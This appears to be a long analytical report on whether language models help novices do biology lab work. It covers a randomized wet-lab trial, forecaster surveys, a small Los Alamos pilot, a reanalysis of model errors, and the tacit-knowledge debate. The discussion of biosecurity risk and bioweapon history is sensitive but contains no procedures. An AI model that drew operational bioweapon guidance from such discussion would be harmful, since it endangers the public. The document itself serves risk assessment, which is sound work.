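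The researchers registered the trial before it began and registered a detailed analysis plan before they learned who had been in which arm. After the study ended, they lowered the pass mark for virus production because the volumes of material they had supplied made the original mark unrealistic. They were still blind to the arms at that point, so it is hard to see how they could have used the change to steer the result. These safeguards also matter because the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

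### Nine people finished

The table gives the success rates for everyone who entered the trial. Hong and colleagues counted people who dropped out as failures.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference in points | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | +4.2 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | +13.6 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
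| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | −2.8 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | +6.3 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | +3.8 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The last row shows the primary outcome, which the researchers chose in advance as the main test. A slightly smaller share of novices completed all three core tasks with models than without, but the difference was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759).

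The model arm did better on two of the three core tasks but worse on the combination because, in that arm, mostly different people produced virus and completed the cloning. The percentages correspond to 14 people in the model arm who produced virus and 12 who completed the cloning, but only four did both. In the control arm, nine produced virus and 14 completed the cloning, and five did both. The primary outcome therefore depended on a handful of people. If one more person had finished in the model arm and one fewer in the control arm, the risk ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79.

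"No significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they are also compatible with many other effects. The confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Only nine participants finished, which is far too few to prove that models don't help in the laboratory.

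The trial was more informative in percentage points. The interval for the change in the share of novices who finished runs from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better, so the data are hard to reconcile with a gain of 15 or 20 points. If a model that outscores virologists enabled novices to do what virologists do, the gain should have been at least that large. The result is good evidence against that version of the bold claim, at least for these tasks over eight weeks.

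### The gain in cell culture

Cell culture showed the clearest sign of a benefit, with 53 of 77 people succeeding in the model arm and 42 of 76 in the control arm. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The difference was statistically significant when Hong and colleagues analyzed only the per-protocol group, the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions or finished everything early. In that group, 51 of 64 people succeeded with models and 40 of 64 without them, a risk ratio of 1.28 (P = 0.025). Someone arguing that models provide real uplift in the laboratory would cite this planned supporting analysis.

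I would not put much weight on the difference between the two P values. The gap between the arms is 11 people in both analyses, but the per-protocol analysis left out 25 people, split almost evenly between the arms, 21 of whom had failed. Removing them made the same 11 people a larger share of a smaller group. A per-protocol analysis also loses some of the protection of random assignment, because the people who keep attending may differ between the arms, though this is less worrying here because the arms lost similar numbers of people.

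The statistical analysis also made it easier to find a benefit from the models. The test was one-sided, so it could detect only a benefit, and a two-sided test would roughly double both P values. Cell culture was one of four tasks that the researchers tested as secondary outcomes, and they did not adjust for the number of tests. If the models had no effect and the four results were independent, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95^4, or nearly one in five.

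Like the success rate, the timing favored the model arm. Half of the model arm had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, while the control arm took until day 45. Averaged over the whole study, success came about six days sooner with models (P = 0.02). People who succeeded typically needed three attempts with models and four without. The researchers had planned the timing comparison but classed it as exploratory, so a later trial would need to confirm any effect it suggests. Together, these results make it more likely than not that models helped with cell culture.

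That gain is slightly larger in percentage points than the one in Zhang and colleagues' study, but the risk ratio is much smaller (1.25 against about 3.4) because more than half of the control arm kept their cells alive and growing with only websites and videos. Hong and colleagues had expected far more of the control arm to fail, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from someone who already knows. Participants could learn this task fairly well from the internet, which left less room for a model to help.

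### What the pooled estimate adds

After seeing how few people had succeeded at the harder tasks, the researchers ran an unplanned analysis. It combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which assumed that access to an AI model had similar effects across tasks. The estimate for each task therefore also uses data from the others, which pulls noisy results towards the average. The analysis also allowed for differences in participants' general ability.

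The analysis gave a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions of the analysis are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The analysis also gave an 85.5% probability that models help at all on a typical task.

The ratio of 1.42 is a reasonable best guess and probably the most useful single number from the trial. It would raise a success rate from 7% to about 10%, or from 55% to 78%.

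The pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, while the participants' actual results gave 0.79. The pooled figure is above 1 because the analysis used information from the individual tasks, including micropipetting and RNA quantification, which weren't part of the core sequence. It is less trustworthy if help with pipetting is a poor guide to help with making a virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the interval as its best estimate of uplift for the average novice, without mentioning that it comes from an unplanned analysis.

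Hong and colleagues also use the upper end of the interval to argue that the average effect on a task is unlikely to exceed 2.6-fold. Zhang and colleagues' risk ratio of 3.4 on written questions is above that limit, which is consistent with models helping less at the bench. But the interval around that ratio extends down to about 2.4, so the two studies' intervals overlap slightly.

### Getting further without finishing

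Counting only successes treats someone who fails at the last step of a task the same as someone who never began. The researchers had registered one intermediate milestone for each of the four main tasks. Participants in the model arm reached the milestone more often in cell culture (75% against 65%), cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA quantification (18% against 9%). In virus production, ten people in each arm reached it. None of the differences was statistically significant.

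An exploratory analysis then split the same four tasks into 22 steps, from reporting that they had started a task to succeeding at it. At 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of participants completed the step in the model arm than in the other arm. The exception was the last step of cloning. Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 of 17. The researchers also estimated how much further participants got on each task with a model, and put the probability that models helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

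The steps within a task aren't independent, so a lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, which would almost never happen by chance. Nobody can complete the fourth step of a task without completing the first three, so an early lead tends to carry through. If ten more people in one arm start a task, and people then drop out of both arms at the same rate, the arm with more starters will lead at every step, even though nothing helped it after the start. The count is closer to four results than to 22, and three of the 22 are the final successes that the researchers had already reported for cell culture, virus production and RNA quantification.

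The results for two of the steps also depended on how the researchers defined completion. In virus production, they set a lower threshold for one step than the registered milestone. Under the registered milestone, the arms would have done equally well. In cloning, one step was requesting the correct materials. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, found that this step had included people who requested wrong materials along with the right ones.

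The remaining finding is more limited, and I find it believable. People with models were more likely to get started and tended to get a bit further. For someone who has never worked in a laboratory, finding out what a task involves and what to ask for is a real obstacle, and a chatbot should be good at removing it. Whether this progress matters for safety depends on whether people who get further in eight weeks would finish with more time, and the trial ended too early to show that.

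### How participants used the models

Participants in the model arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day and spent more time with the models than on any single website. Some hardly used the models, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) over the study.

Participants in both arms most often named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and in the model arm it came ahead of every individual language model. This comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because people who liked them could split their votes between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while YouTube had no close rival. Still, participants with access to the highest-scoring models in the world often turned to videos of other people doing the work. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey things like sterile technique better than text does.

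Participants could also upload images to the models. For example, they could photograph a dish of cells and ask whether the cells looked healthy, a task similar to the VCT questions that include an image. But 40% of the model arm never uploaded an image to OpenAI's or Google's models. The share who never uploaded one to any model may be lower, because Claude's records didn't include uploaded files and Claude produced about a quarter of all tokens.

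Between the second week and the eighth, people in the model arm became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the control arm became more convinced that models would have helped. The two arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the model arm's loss of confidence probably wasn't a reaction to a harder experience in the laboratory. The control arm was judging help it had only imagined, so it hadn't encountered the models' wrong answers.

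Wrong answers hindered participants most in cloning, where they needed the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend materials. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control arm, but they weren't noticeably quicker to submit a correct one. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

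Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people who used models more did better in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. The estimated odds of success were 1.39 times as high for heavier users, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a substantial benefit remains possible. The comparison could also understate how useful the models were, because people who are stuck ask more questions.

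The reasoning test was a better predictor. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher (about 12 points in this group) had 1.91 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. The odds ratio for having models works out to about 1.8, so a one-standard-deviation difference in reasoning score went with about as large a difference in the odds as having models did. This comparison is rough because the researchers assigned the models at random but could not assign reasoning ability.

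Luca Righetti, in his post for METR (2026), points out that the results of a trial like this depend on both what a model can do and how well people use it. Participants may have been slow to learn how to get good help, and outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. He concludes that the trial might understate how much models can help novices in the real world, though he also thinks it shows that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

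### What forecasters expected

The claim about experts is based on a survey as well as Righetti's impression. While the trial was under way, Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues then asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) what share of participants in each arm would complete the three core tasks.

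| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Every group expected models to help, but the result for the model arm was about a fifth of the overall median forecast. The overall median forecasts for the two arms were 15 points apart, a gap well outside the range that fits the trial's data. People who knew the field had made roughly the inference this report examines, from benchmark scores to help for novices, and had forecast too large an effect.

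The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mostly because they overestimated what novices could do unaided. They expected 30% of people to finish without a model, more than four times the actual rate. Their two medians were 10 points apart, close to the superforecasters' 8, and the ratio between them was smaller than the superforecasters'. People who have done something for years can easily forget how hard it was at the start. With only 17 virologists, though, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and Parry and colleagues don't draw firm conclusions about whose judgment is better.

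The respondents had also estimated the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. "Major" meant at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Of the 65 people, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, although the post's summary describes most forecasters as revising their estimates down slightly. The post also gives two different starting figures for all 77 respondents, 0.3% in the main text and 0.2% in a footnote. If the footnote is right, the fall is no bigger than the effect of leaving out the 12 people who didn't come back.

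A small change in the forecast outbreak risk is defensible, because an outbreak depends on many things besides what novices can do at the bench, and the risk also includes accidents in professional laboratories. The respondents made a larger cut to their forecasts of novices' ability to complete a full virus-making procedure. They also thought a different result would have mattered. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, they gave a median outbreak risk of 0.7%.

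### A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

Hong and colleagues know of a few other hands-on studies, but all were short or had at most ten participants. For one of these, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, who had no laboratory experience. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants had two attempts at getting harmless bacteria to make a human protein, a task that took about three days.

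On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed all three days, compared with one of the five without. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three. Chemical analysis then looked for the protein itself and found it in the samples of three people with the model and two without. (The text of the paper says that one more person in the control group finished on the second attempt, but its table of results shows two.)

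Romero-Severson and colleagues call these results consistent with uplift, but they are also consistent with a wide range of other effects, including none. If the model made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed on the first attempt anyway, chance would put at least three of them in the model group about 26% of the time. Staff also helped anyone in either group who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word another prompt, so participants had expert help that a novice working alone would not have.

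The researchers' observations were the more useful part of the pilot. In preliminary sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could talk and watch through a camera. They found it distracting and mostly used text instead. Its answers also repeatedly included an instruction to press a red button, which the equipment did not have. Switching to o1 seemed to solve that problem, but participants then complained that its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work down. Written benchmarks don't reward brevity or test whether a model is right about the equipment a person is using.

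The researchers conclude that uplift studies should give up on statistical significance and concentrate on describing how people and models interact. I think that goes too far. Observation can explain why a novice failed, but only a large enough comparison can show whether the model changed the outcome. Because too many people without the model could finish the task, the researchers also recommend choosing tasks that hardly anyone in the control group can complete. That advice looks less safe after the larger trial, in which hardly anyone in either arm could complete Hong and colleagues' core sequence.

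### No laboratory results yet for 2026 models

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial that gave novices 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues, writing on 6 November, still treat such trials as yet to come and expect newer models to produce more uplift.

After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only slightly more participants to finish with newer models. Their median prediction was that 7% of the model arm would finish in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in a repeat in 2030. Half of them put the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range given that their median forecast for the 2025 trial, 27%, had been too high. Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, and the same could happen with laboratory results.

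A repeat of the trial would be easier to interpret than the original. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how many novices could do this work unaided, but Righetti argues in the METR post that there is now a baseline for judging a result such as a 15-point gain.

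## Why novices got less help than the scores suggested

The models in Active Site's trial could outscore most virologists on written troubleshooting questions, yet participants who had them were no more likely to finish the core tasks than the control arm. Rodriguez and colleagues describe how readers of the trial disagreed about why. Some took the result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, and others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't advanced enough to help. The models may also have been able to give good advice that the novices didn't know how to get or didn't recognise.

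### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

Suppose a student's onion slide is full of air bubbles and she asks a chatbot for help. She might type "my cells look round, is that normal?" without mentioning the cover slip, so the chatbot explains why some cells are round. She might describe everything properly and still get the wrong diagnosis. Or she might get the right diagnosis and remedy, lower the next cover slip at an angle, and trap air again because she has never done it before.

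A novice's failure is due to poor questioning or judgement if the same model would have given a competent user correct advice, or if it gave the novice correct advice and she didn't use it. A tester can check whether the novice could have got the right answer by having an expert put the same problem to the same model.

If the model makes the mistake even when the user supplies everything relevant, the novice failed because the advice was wrong. An expert would get a bad answer too. A better model would have prevented the failure, but training the novice to ask better questions would not.

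A lack of tacit knowledge explains a novice's failure if the novice had correct advice, believed it and tried to follow it, and clearer wording would not have helped. Evidence for this would be people who fail with correct instructions, then succeed after a demonstration or enough practice.

A single failed experiment can have several of these causes. A vague question makes a wrong answer more likely, and a novice who can't tell that the answer is wrong will act on it. Whether to blame the novice or the model depends partly on what one expects from a model, since a better one might have asked about the cover slip before answering.

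Wrong advice is the only one of these explanations that a benchmark can test without human participants, provided its questions are well chosen. Researchers can detect poor questioning only by having novices question the model, and a lack of manual skill only by having novices do the work.

### What participants used at the bench

Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, published their reanalysis on 6 November 2026. They reconstructed participants' timelines from the trial's records and analysed their conversations with the models. They looked first at the start of the cloning task, where participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and choose a suitable way to join them. This step can be done entirely on a computer, because the answer follows from a close reading of the sequences.

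The team chose this step because participants had to get it right to succeed later, a model with enough context should have been able to give the correct answer, and the outcome was fairly easy to check in the participants' notebooks.

In Hong and colleagues' original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the model arm requested materials, and 56 of those people requested the right ones. Since only 12 went on to make the right product, it looked as though the other 44 had known what to do but failed at the lab work.

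But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The original coding gave them credit even though this didn't show that they knew which pieces to use. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore used the notebooks to record which pieces each person had used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time.

| Stage of the cloning task | People in the model arm |
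|---|---|
| Entered the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Requested the right pieces, with or without wrong ones | 56 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Used the right pieces and the right method | 29 |
| Made the right product | 12 |

Of the 29 people who started the laboratory work with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%. If 56 people had started with such a plan, the same 12 successes would give a rate of 21%, and the laboratory work would look much harder.

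The team says the rate "could be as high as" 41%, but this is probably an upper limit. The 31 people who used the wrong pieces or the wrong method might have failed at the bench anyway. They may also have been less careful or less able than the people who chose correctly, in which case they would probably have succeeded less often even with the right plan.

Coding the last attempt also raises the figure. Someone might have started with the right pieces, failed because of clumsy handling, mistakenly blamed the pieces and switched to the wrong ones. The recoding would count that person as having chosen wrongly, even though the original failure was due to handling.

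In the same counts, 65 people did not succeed: 17 never requested any materials, 31 ended with the wrong pieces or method, and 17 had both right and still failed. Wrong choices therefore account for more of the failures than bench work with a correct plan does, but even on the most generous reading, 17 of the 29 people with a correct plan did not make the product.

The team found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice in their conversations with participants, and it reasonably concluded that these mistakes may partly explain the low uplift. But models may not have misled all 27 people who had the wrong pieces of DNA in their notebooks. Some may not have asked a model, and others may have ignored a correct answer.

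### How much uplift the wrong choices could have cost

All of these counts come from the model arm. Measuring how much the wrong choices reduced uplift would require recoding the control arm's notebooks in the same way. People in the control arm chose from the same bank with only the internet to help them, and 14 of the 76 made the right product, so at least those 14 found the right pieces and method.

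Results from the rest of the control arm could completely change the interpretation. If most of those participants also chose wrongly, the step was hard for everyone, and a model that got it right would have given its users an advantage. If nearly all of them chose correctly, the models made people worse at a step they could have managed without help. Counts from one arm can explain why people failed, but they can't distinguish between these cases.

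The figures do allow a rough upper limit on how much better advice could have helped. If it had given all 60 people who requested materials the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have made the product. That is 32% of the model arm, 14 points above the control arm's actual rate of 18%. If the 31 people who chose wrongly had succeeded only half as often as the others even with better advice, about 18 people would have made the product and the lead would have been about 5 points.

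Bad advice on this one step could therefore have hidden a small or even sizeable gain in cloning, but not a dramatic gain in the trial's main outcome. That outcome required finishing all three core tasks, and only 14 people in the model arm managed virus production, which was one of them.

### Newer models and badly written questions

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. An illustration at the top of their article shows a mid-2025 model recommending the wrong pieces and the wrong joining method, and a 2026 model recommending the right ones. They also found that the older models handled low-quality prompts much worse than the newer ones.

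The finding about prompts makes it harder to separate mistakes caused by the novices from those caused by the models. If an older model answers a carefully written question correctly but a sloppy one incorrectly, and a newer model answers both correctly, the sloppy question must have contained enough information. Either better training for the participants or a better model could have prevented the mistake.

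The reanalysis team concludes that the trial's models gave less help than a current text-based source could have given. Turner (2026), a research dean at the University of Virginia, quotes this passage without comment in *November 2026 links*. The conclusion follows from the team's findings as a claim about the quality of advice. It doesn't establish how many more novices would have finished with better advice, because they would still have had to carry it out.

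A separate RAND test also found a difference between generations of models. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes how eight models designed DNA on a computer for a laboratory machine to make. Models released before GPT-5, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, consistently missed one requirement, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all met it. A few lines of code could have fixed the oversight, but it would have spoiled the result in the laboratory.

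For most of Active Site's trial, participants had only models from the weaker side of that divide. They had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and the other two models did not exist yet. The RAND test involved a different design problem and no novices, so it can't confirm the reanalysis, but it makes it more plausible that the earlier models could have extensive biology knowledge and still make a mistake that ruins the work.

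The reanalysis is also a reason to be careful with small differences in VCT scores. VCT's questions already contain the relevant details, so the test doesn't penalize a model for handling incomplete questions poorly. If the newer models also got better at answering incomplete questions, their usefulness to novices may have grown more than the 15-point rise in VCT scores since o3 suggests.

### A mistake that a benchmark could have caught

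Choosing pieces of DNA from a bank takes place entirely on a computer and has a right answer that a tester can check. A benchmark could have included this problem, or a hundred like it, and measured how often each model got it right. This task therefore doesn't fit the usual explanation for the gap between test scores and laboratory results, which is that benchmarks leave out the work done away from a computer.

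VCT was unlikely to reveal the weakness because it leaves out general molecular biology, which includes this step. ProtocolQA tests the ability to repair a faulty procedure, which is a different skill from the one this step requires. High scores on these tests were therefore weak evidence about this part of the cloning task.

On other tests, the best models of the period did not do as well as the o3 result might suggest. They got only about half of MBCT right, and about 60% of LAB-Bench, which includes questions about DNA sequences. Someone forecasting the cloning results from those scores would have been less optimistic than someone who had heard only that o3 beat 94% of virologists.

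Part of the forecasting error came from treating a score in one subject as a measure of the whole job. More careful test design can reduce that error without laboratory studies of novices.

### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

A person can under-rely on a fallible adviser by rejecting, or never asking for, advice that would have been right. They can also over-rely on the adviser by acting on wrong advice.

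A novice who copies one model's answer to every written question gets exactly that model's score. Over-reliance can't lower her score below the model's, because the model's score already reflects the mistakes she copies. If she does worse than the model, she must have rejected correct answers, failed to get them from the model, or used a weaker model.

That seems to have happened on VCT, where novices with models scored 27.7% and o3 alone scored about 44%. If o3 would have scored the same on the questions the novices saw, and the novices were right only where o3 would have been, then they correctly answered about 63% of the questions o3 could answer (27.7/44). If they also got some right that o3 would have missed, that share was lower.

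Hindustan Times compares the novices' 28% with scores of 55% to 61% for models alone, which makes the gap look much bigger. The higher scores are from the latest models, which the novices never used, so much of the difference comes from a year of progress in AI.

In other fields too, people using an AI system tend to do worse than the system would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to beat the person alone when the person was stronger, but to do worse than the system alone when the system was stronger, as it is when a novice consults a model that outscores virologists.

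Uplift is a different comparison, between people with AI and people without it, and the same review found that people with AI generally did better. A novice can fail to use much of the information a model could provide and still do much better than they would alone, as the novices on VCT did. Most of the experiments in the review also predate modern chatbots, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a user can ask follow-up questions.

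In a large medical trial of chatbots, about 1,000 adults in the UK used one of three language models to help them identify the conditions behind ten medical scenarios and decide what to do, while about 300 others worked without one. The models were far better at identifying the conditions on their own than participants were when using them, and these participants did no better than the control group. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a mismatch between the AI's advice and what patients understand, and recommends systems that guide users towards giving clinically useful information.

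Participants in that trial didn't have to keep cells alive or measure liquids, so a lack of manual skill can't explain the result. The models were older than the ones Active Site used, and describing symptoms differs from describing a failed experiment. But the trial is still strong evidence that a model's knowledge can fail to reach the person using it, even when the task is done entirely in words.

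Over-reliance can also leave a novice unsure whether an experiment failed because of the advice or her own technique. Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that people who don't know enough about a field can't judge whether AI guidance about it is accurate. The cloning notebooks fit her argument, since 27 people had the wrong pieces of DNA in their final attempt.

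Active Site's participants probably made both kinds of mistake. Those who never sent the models a photograph missed any help they could have got with how their cells looked. Participants also came to doubt the models more, which may have been a sensible response to bad answers but could have led them to ignore some good ones too.

Telling novices to trust models more would lead them to reject less correct advice but accept more wrong advice. Whether that helps overall depends on how often the model is right about the step in question. As a made-up example, suppose a novice chooses correctly 30% of the time with only the internet. She would do worse by copying a model that is right 20% of the time and much better by copying one that is right 80% of the time. Second-guessing the more accurate model would mostly make her choices worse. Advice to trust the model on the choice of DNA pieces could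 have been harmful in mid-2025 and good a year later.

### The case for a tacit-knowledge barrier

The remaining 17 people had the right pieces and method but still failed at cloning. Of the people in the reanalysis, they are the most likely to have failed for lack of tacit knowledge, although some may have run out of time or followed bad advice at a later step.

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), another University of Virginia commentary, traces this idea to the economist Friedrich von Hayek and the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi argued in the 1960s that science depends on explicit methods and also on know-how that people pass on through traditions and practice. Romero-Severson and colleagues apply the idea to AI, writing that the main barrier for an untrained person in biology is more often skill than knowledge. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden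 Gate Institute for AI, stresses muscle memory and sense memory, and argues that people acquire them from hands-on mentors.

Ouagrham-Gormley offers the most developed version of this argument, based on the history of state weapons programmes. When the Soviet Union moved production of its anthrax weapon to a plant in Kazakhstan, the staff there had extensive written instructions and samples, but the work still took them five years. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute that had designed the weapon came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took a further three years of experiments.

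On her account, a written protocol can contain only the knowledge its authors could put into words. It is also written for the conditions in their laboratory, and other laboratories have different equipment, water and staff. Instructions from an AI model would have the same limits, even if they were flawless. Some of the missing knowledge belongs to individuals who may not realise they have it, and some exists only in a team that works together, so it is lost when the team breaks up.

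The Soviet case is good evidence that documents are sometimes not enough even for trained staff. But the plant's staff were trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, and much of the difficulty was in adapting a whole process to a new site. Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory and separate, simplified tasks. We therefore can't infer much from the Soviet case about whether one novice can learn to keep cells alive in eight weeks, or from the trial about whether a group could carry out a whole programme. Ouagrham-Gormley criticizes current assessments for isolating one stage of the work, and Active Site's trial has the same limitation, as Hong and colleagues more or less acknowledge.

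### The case against it

In December 2025, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey published a RAND paper arguing that people should stop presuming tacit knowledge is necessary for making biological weapons. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* explains that they divide tacit knowledge into smaller capabilities that someone could describe in words, so a model could supply the description. They also think AI companies have underestimated the risk, partly because the companies counted on tacit knowledge as a barrier and partly because existing benchmarks poorly match what success requires. They want new benchmarks built around those requirements.

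Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who taught himself difficult chemistry from the internet well enough to build a bomb. He had no scientific training, and his notes describe practical decisions and repeated troubleshooting as well as written instructions. They judge that his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations people use with animal viruses.

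Breivik's case shows that one determined person managed without a mentor. But it was chosen after the fact, so it can't show how often such attempts succeed, and he worked with chemicals, which, unlike living cultures, don't die if handled badly. Like the control arm, Breivik used only the internet. If people like him can already learn what they need from websites, the barrier is lower than Ouagrham-Gormley believes, but an AI model also has less to add.

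The disagreement is partly about what "tacit knowledge" means. Brent and McKelvey's RAND paper defines it as knowledge that people can't easily articulate, so anything a model can explain is no longer tacit. Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that colleagues can make some of it explicit by working side by side, but objects to treating that part as the whole. If a model explained a hundred tricks of the trade, Brent and McKelvey would count that as progress against the barrier, but she would think much of the barrier remained.

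*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia et al., 2026), by scientists at SecureBio, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that people could write down but often haven't. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily experience, and "communal" tacit knowledge belongs to groups. The paper argues that, for judging risk, the kind of tacit knowledge matters less than how long a skill takes to acquire and whether a dangerous outcome depends on it.

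| Skill | Time to acquire, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

The authors base these estimates on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They accept that a lack of expert judgement holds novices back, but they believe the simplest route to misuse needs only the foundational skills. They note that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year.

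Those figures show that basic skills are common, but not that people can easily learn them alone. Most of these students had teachers, which Ouagrham-Gormley and Olvera say novices need. SecureBio isn't neutral, since it writes VCT and some of the other tests at issue, and Mak also worked on the reanalysis, so the argument is worth checking against data from elsewhere.

### What the laboratory results say about the dispute

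Active Site's control arm provides some of that data. Most of its members passed the pipetting task, and more than half succeeded at cell culture, without anyone showing them how. That fits Jia and colleagues' view of basic technique. Participants did badly on the harder tasks, but the average participant had only 148 hours of sessions, less than four full-time weeks. The SecureBio table lists weeks to months just for carrying out a procedure reliably.

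A low completion rate after eight part-time weeks could mean that tacit knowledge blocks novices permanently or that they need more time.

The pattern across tasks suggests that a lack of manual skill was not the main reason the models helped so little. If it were, the models should have helped least with work that depended on touch and observation, and most with work that involved a lot of analysis on a computer. But the largest gain was in cell culture, which requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. In cloning, which involves sequence analysis, the model arm did slightly worse than the control arm.

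Active Site reports signs that models modestly improved performance by helping with tasks that involve tacit knowledge. The numbers are too small to be sure that the models helped more with the cell task than with the DNA task. But the apparent difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that tacit knowledge alone explains the disappointing results, and it is what one would expect if the models gave decent advice about cells and poor advice about DNA.

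YouTube was popular in both arms, which further complicates the dispute. If participants learned sterile technique by watching strangers demonstrate it on video, that supports the claim that text can't convey the skill but undermines the much stronger claim that only a mentor can.

How well benchmarks predict help to novices depends largely on which missing skills stop them. VCT concentrates on difficult troubleshooting, which is near the bottom of the SecureBio table. If Jia and colleagues are right that basic skills are enough for the simplest dangerous projects, VCT measures help that a novice may seldom need, and a high score is little evidence that a model can give the help she needs in her first month. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the score measures only the explicit part of the knowledge the work requires.

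The answer would also affect which threats to guard against most. In another passage that Turner quotes, the reanalysis team writes that if tacit knowledge really is insurmountable, biosecurity specialists should worry more about insiders who already have the skills, and about AI agents that misuse contract or automated laboratories. Neither threat relies on a novice to do the hands-on work.

Neither the Active Site trial nor the Los Alamos pilot was designed to test whether novices mainly lacked good advice or a teacher. A direct test would give every novice expert-checked advice and give half of them a teacher as well. If the teacher made a large difference, a better chatbot would probably not close the gap. If most novices without a teacher also succeeded, the main obstacle in 2025 was poor advice or the novices' inability to recognise good advice.

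## How an interactive evaluation is designed

In an interactive evaluation, the user's next message depends on the model's last answer. For example, a student asks about the round shapes on her onion slide, tries the fix the model suggests, and comes back with a new question. If a tester sends a fixed series of ten messages regardless of the model's replies, the test has many turns but isn't interactive. An early mistake can't send the conversation in the wrong direction, because the tester wrote the later messages in advance.

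An evaluation is sustained if it lasts long enough for the user to act on the model's advice, see the result and ask again. An hour may be enough for a coding problem, but a laboratory test may need weeks because cells take days to grow.

### Features that vary independently

The user in an interactive evaluation can be a person or a second language model playing one. A simulated user costs less but may not behave like a novice. The number of turns and the length of the test are separate choices, because someone can exchange thirty messages with a chatbot in ten minutes, while someone working in a lab may ask three questions a day for two months.

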